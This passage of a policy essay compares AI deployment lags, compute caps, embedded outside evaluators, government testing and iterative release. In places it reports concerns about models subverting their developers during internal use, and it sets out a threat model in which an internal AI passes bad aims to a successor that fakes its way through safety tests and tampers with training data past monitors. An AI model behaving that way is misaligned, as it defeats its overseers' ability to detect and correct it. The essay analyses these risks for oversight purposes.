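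elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that limiting the share of computing power a company spends on making models more capable would work about as well as a lag, or slightly better. They would ideally use both. A cap would slow development sooner, but it wouldn't reserve any time for testing a particular model before the company starts to rely on it.

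A common objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which a slower pace wouldn't remove. This depends on export controls continuing to work, a weakness Parrack discusses. The objection is not very strong for a two-week wait in any case.

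### Testers inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing should start much earlier. Before anyone sets a launch date, staff may misuse a powerful model, the model may act against its developers while they are using it, and thieves may steal its weights. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but it also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to check for dangerous ones during development. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later made a similar argument to Axios. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during one of OpenAI's internal tests, considerably strengthened that argument.

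A half-trained checkpoint may behave differently from the finished model, so early testing doesn't remove the need for later testing. Early testing also requires giving evaluators access to training data, internal logs and unreleased models, which companies guard closely.

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors are a test of how much access a company will give. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

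Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Four months is plainly better suited to these questions than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

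METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's own monitors missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this is useful but looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

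Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but agrees with other critics that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. An employee can come across a problem nobody asked about, but these assessors work on agreed topics and receive what OpenAI thinks each topic requires. This limit matters most for problems nobody expected. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff had several warnings but hadn't connected them, and an assessor studying a different training run might not have seen any of them.

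Even so, long access can reveal things that a week of testing one finished model before launch can't, such as how quickly a company's models are improving. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

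### Government testing

Government testers in Britain and the United States mostly depend on companies' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. CAISI got a week with Claude Opus 4.5 and another with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has let UK AISI see inside some of its safeguards.

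This arrangement lets skilled government staff start work without waiting for a law. But a company in a hurry can offer fewer days for testing, and the institute can do little more in response than publish a complaint or withhold its findings.

The US government has sometimes used stronger powers. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that in 2026 the government delayed Claude Fable's deployment by placing export controls on the model, and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Export controls are a blunt way to get more testing, because they can stop a sale without giving any evaluator access to the model.

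State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish an assessment of its catastrophic risks and information about their evaluations, including outsiders' role in them. New York's RAISE Act adds similar requirements from the start of 2027. A company can meet these requirements after a very short outside test, as long as it reports the test accurately.

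OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power a federal evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares their proposals, which came out eight days apart. OpenAI's wouldn't let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's, which resembles the testing of aircraft, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The Institute adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs doesn't exist yet, including defined thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments.

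Amodei's November outline would go beyond testing before launch by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or evaluators they license would test the models. The government could stop training, internal use or sales, but would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

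Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature, but still prefers such a process to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Officials could also abuse the power or use it incompetently. A fixed wait reduces that risk because checking a date takes much less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe enough. However, it delays safe models for as long as dangerous ones.

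### Promises that depend on rivals

Without such laws, the companies' own rules matter more, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs depend partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI can relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and it stays more protective than the rival. This makes some sense if, for example, an attacker needs 40 hours to break OpenAI's model but only one to break a rival's equally capable model. A sensible attacker will use the rival's, so cutting OpenAI's figure to 20 hours does little extra harm, and keeping it at 40 may only drive customers away.

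But the rival may repair its safeguards the following week, leaving OpenAI's weakened model as the easier target. Attackers may also want something that only OpenAI's model does well. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, though it has a commercial reason to want a particular answer.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does limit how far standards can fall. If every company followed the same clause, standards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but not below them, and a company without such a clause would have to start the decline. The clause would be more reassuring if OpenAI also promised to restore its old requirements once the rival improved.

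Anthropic also had less careful rivals in mind when it removed the promise to pause training from its scaling policy in February 2026. In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices more effectively than one that is behind.

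Häggström rejects this reasoning. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible, but to gain time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the promise. The Straits Times reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used some of that time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement of training.

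Lifland estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, and thinks that figure is slightly too low. Even if the estimate is right, 18,000 repairs are a substantial result. But Anthropic chose these delays and can end them at any time. It also set itself a 14-day waiting period while recommending at least 60 days for the industry, a difference The Straits Times attributes to pressure from investors and competition. Anthropic had become a public company that month. A voluntary pause seems to last about as long as the company thinks commercial pressure allows, so a legal minimum would mostly add days that competition now prevents.

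### The case for releasing early

Supporters of iterative deployment would put less effort into extending tests before release and more into learning from what happens afterwards. Real use creates situations that testers don't think of. Hobbyists soon put in more hours than a small red team, and ordinary users bring problems, moods and habits that no test set contains. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also notes that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only in the complex conditions of actual use, but it concludes that governments should regulate AI before development begins. Which side is right depends largely on whether the developer can undo harm after discovering it.

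Defenders can also benefit from early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* credits the programme with a measurable spike in cybersecurity capabilities and with making more people aware of the dangers. It proposes making the programme a standard release process.

The AI Futures Project thinks that such limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release. That is probably too harsh for cybersecurity, where a few engineers who maintain widely used software can repair a flaw for everyone. But it seems right about society's understanding of AI, because researchers, journalists and officials learn much more from using a model themselves than from reading a company's description of it.

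Delaying a release also delays its benefits to users. If a new model saves each of 10 million users one more hour a week than the old one, a four-week delay means they lose 40 million hours in total. Some of those users will be doing medical research or fixing security holes.

Delaying public release also widens the gap between what companies use internally and what the public can see. The AI Futures Project describes how this could increase the worst risks. A company first uses a new AI internally to build a more capable one. If the first AI has bad aims, it may pass them on, and its successor may be good enough at faking to pass a safety test. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it made the crucial mistake months ago. Delaying release at that point is too late to prevent the mistake, and it keeps outsiders from noticing how far the technology has advanced. The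 AI Futures Project tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

The gap between internal use and public release can already be long. Anthropic's staff started using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, about three and a half months before the public got Claude Fable 5.

Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. Patel (2026) proposes combining this rule with Amodei's waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Under Patel's proposal, a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days.

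Patel expects the gap to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes classifiers, legal work and extra training for customers' needs, which slow research, and the leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. He also argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model shouldn't trust the model to build a more powerful one. If its monitors can't catch a user who is making a weapon, they probably can't catch a group of agents tampering with training data.

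This argument works well for monitors but less well for jailbreaks. A model may behave well for honest staff even though a determined criminal could jailbreak it. A company could reasonably keep such a model internal for a while if it had strong evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

Patel's rule might also shorten testing before release. The 90 days start only when the public gets the model, so every extra day of red-teaming would delay the next model as well as the revenue from this one. In the square-root model, that raises c and shortens the developer's optimal testing time. Patel says companies should take the time to build proper safeguards, but his rule gives them a new reason to hurry. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a minimum testing window and starting the 90 days after it ends.

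### Harms that can't be undone

Learning from use works badly when a developer can't act on what it learns, as when a model's weights can be downloaded. A developer could still get some of the benefit by running the model as a hosted service for a few months and publishing the weights only after fixing the problems users found. This would take some time and give attackers a chance to practise, but the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

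Users also carry risks that they haven't knowingly accepted, while the company collects most of the revenue. Few of the people who talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o knew they were helping OpenAI evaluate an update. The opt-in trials that OpenAI promised afterwards partly address this, but they don't protect people who never use the product, such as Hugging Face's customers or fraud victims.

More evidence also doesn't help if the company doesn't respond to it, as the Raines allege OpenAI failed to do. Iterative deployment can justify a shorter test only if the developer measures the harm in question, looks at the results, and is willing to withdraw a popular model.

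Some harms are too large to learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe. After 20 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, and the developer may have learned very little about the catastrophic release from the 19 that went well. Small, frequent releases make ordinary failures smaller and easier to trace, but they don't reduce the risk of catastrophe unless each release reveals a warning before a catastrophe happens.

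The AI Futures Project accepts part of this. It thinks delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. It finds the effect less clear over the next one to five years, and expects delay to do more harm than good after that. It considered the catastrophic risk from Mythos low and would have released the model soon after training. Anthropic held Mythos back because of its cyberattack capabilities, so the two organizations seem to disagree about the size of the danger at least as much as about the principle.

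How long a developer should restrict an ability may depend on the subject. The AI Futures Project suggests that attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much. A model that refuses to discuss software flaws, however, also stops people trying to repair them. This favours long restrictions on dangerous biology and early, supervised access for cyber defenders. The project also warns that a long restriction followed by the sudden release of a much stronger model could leave society less prepared than a series of smaller steps, so a developer that holds an ability back should eventually widen access gradually.
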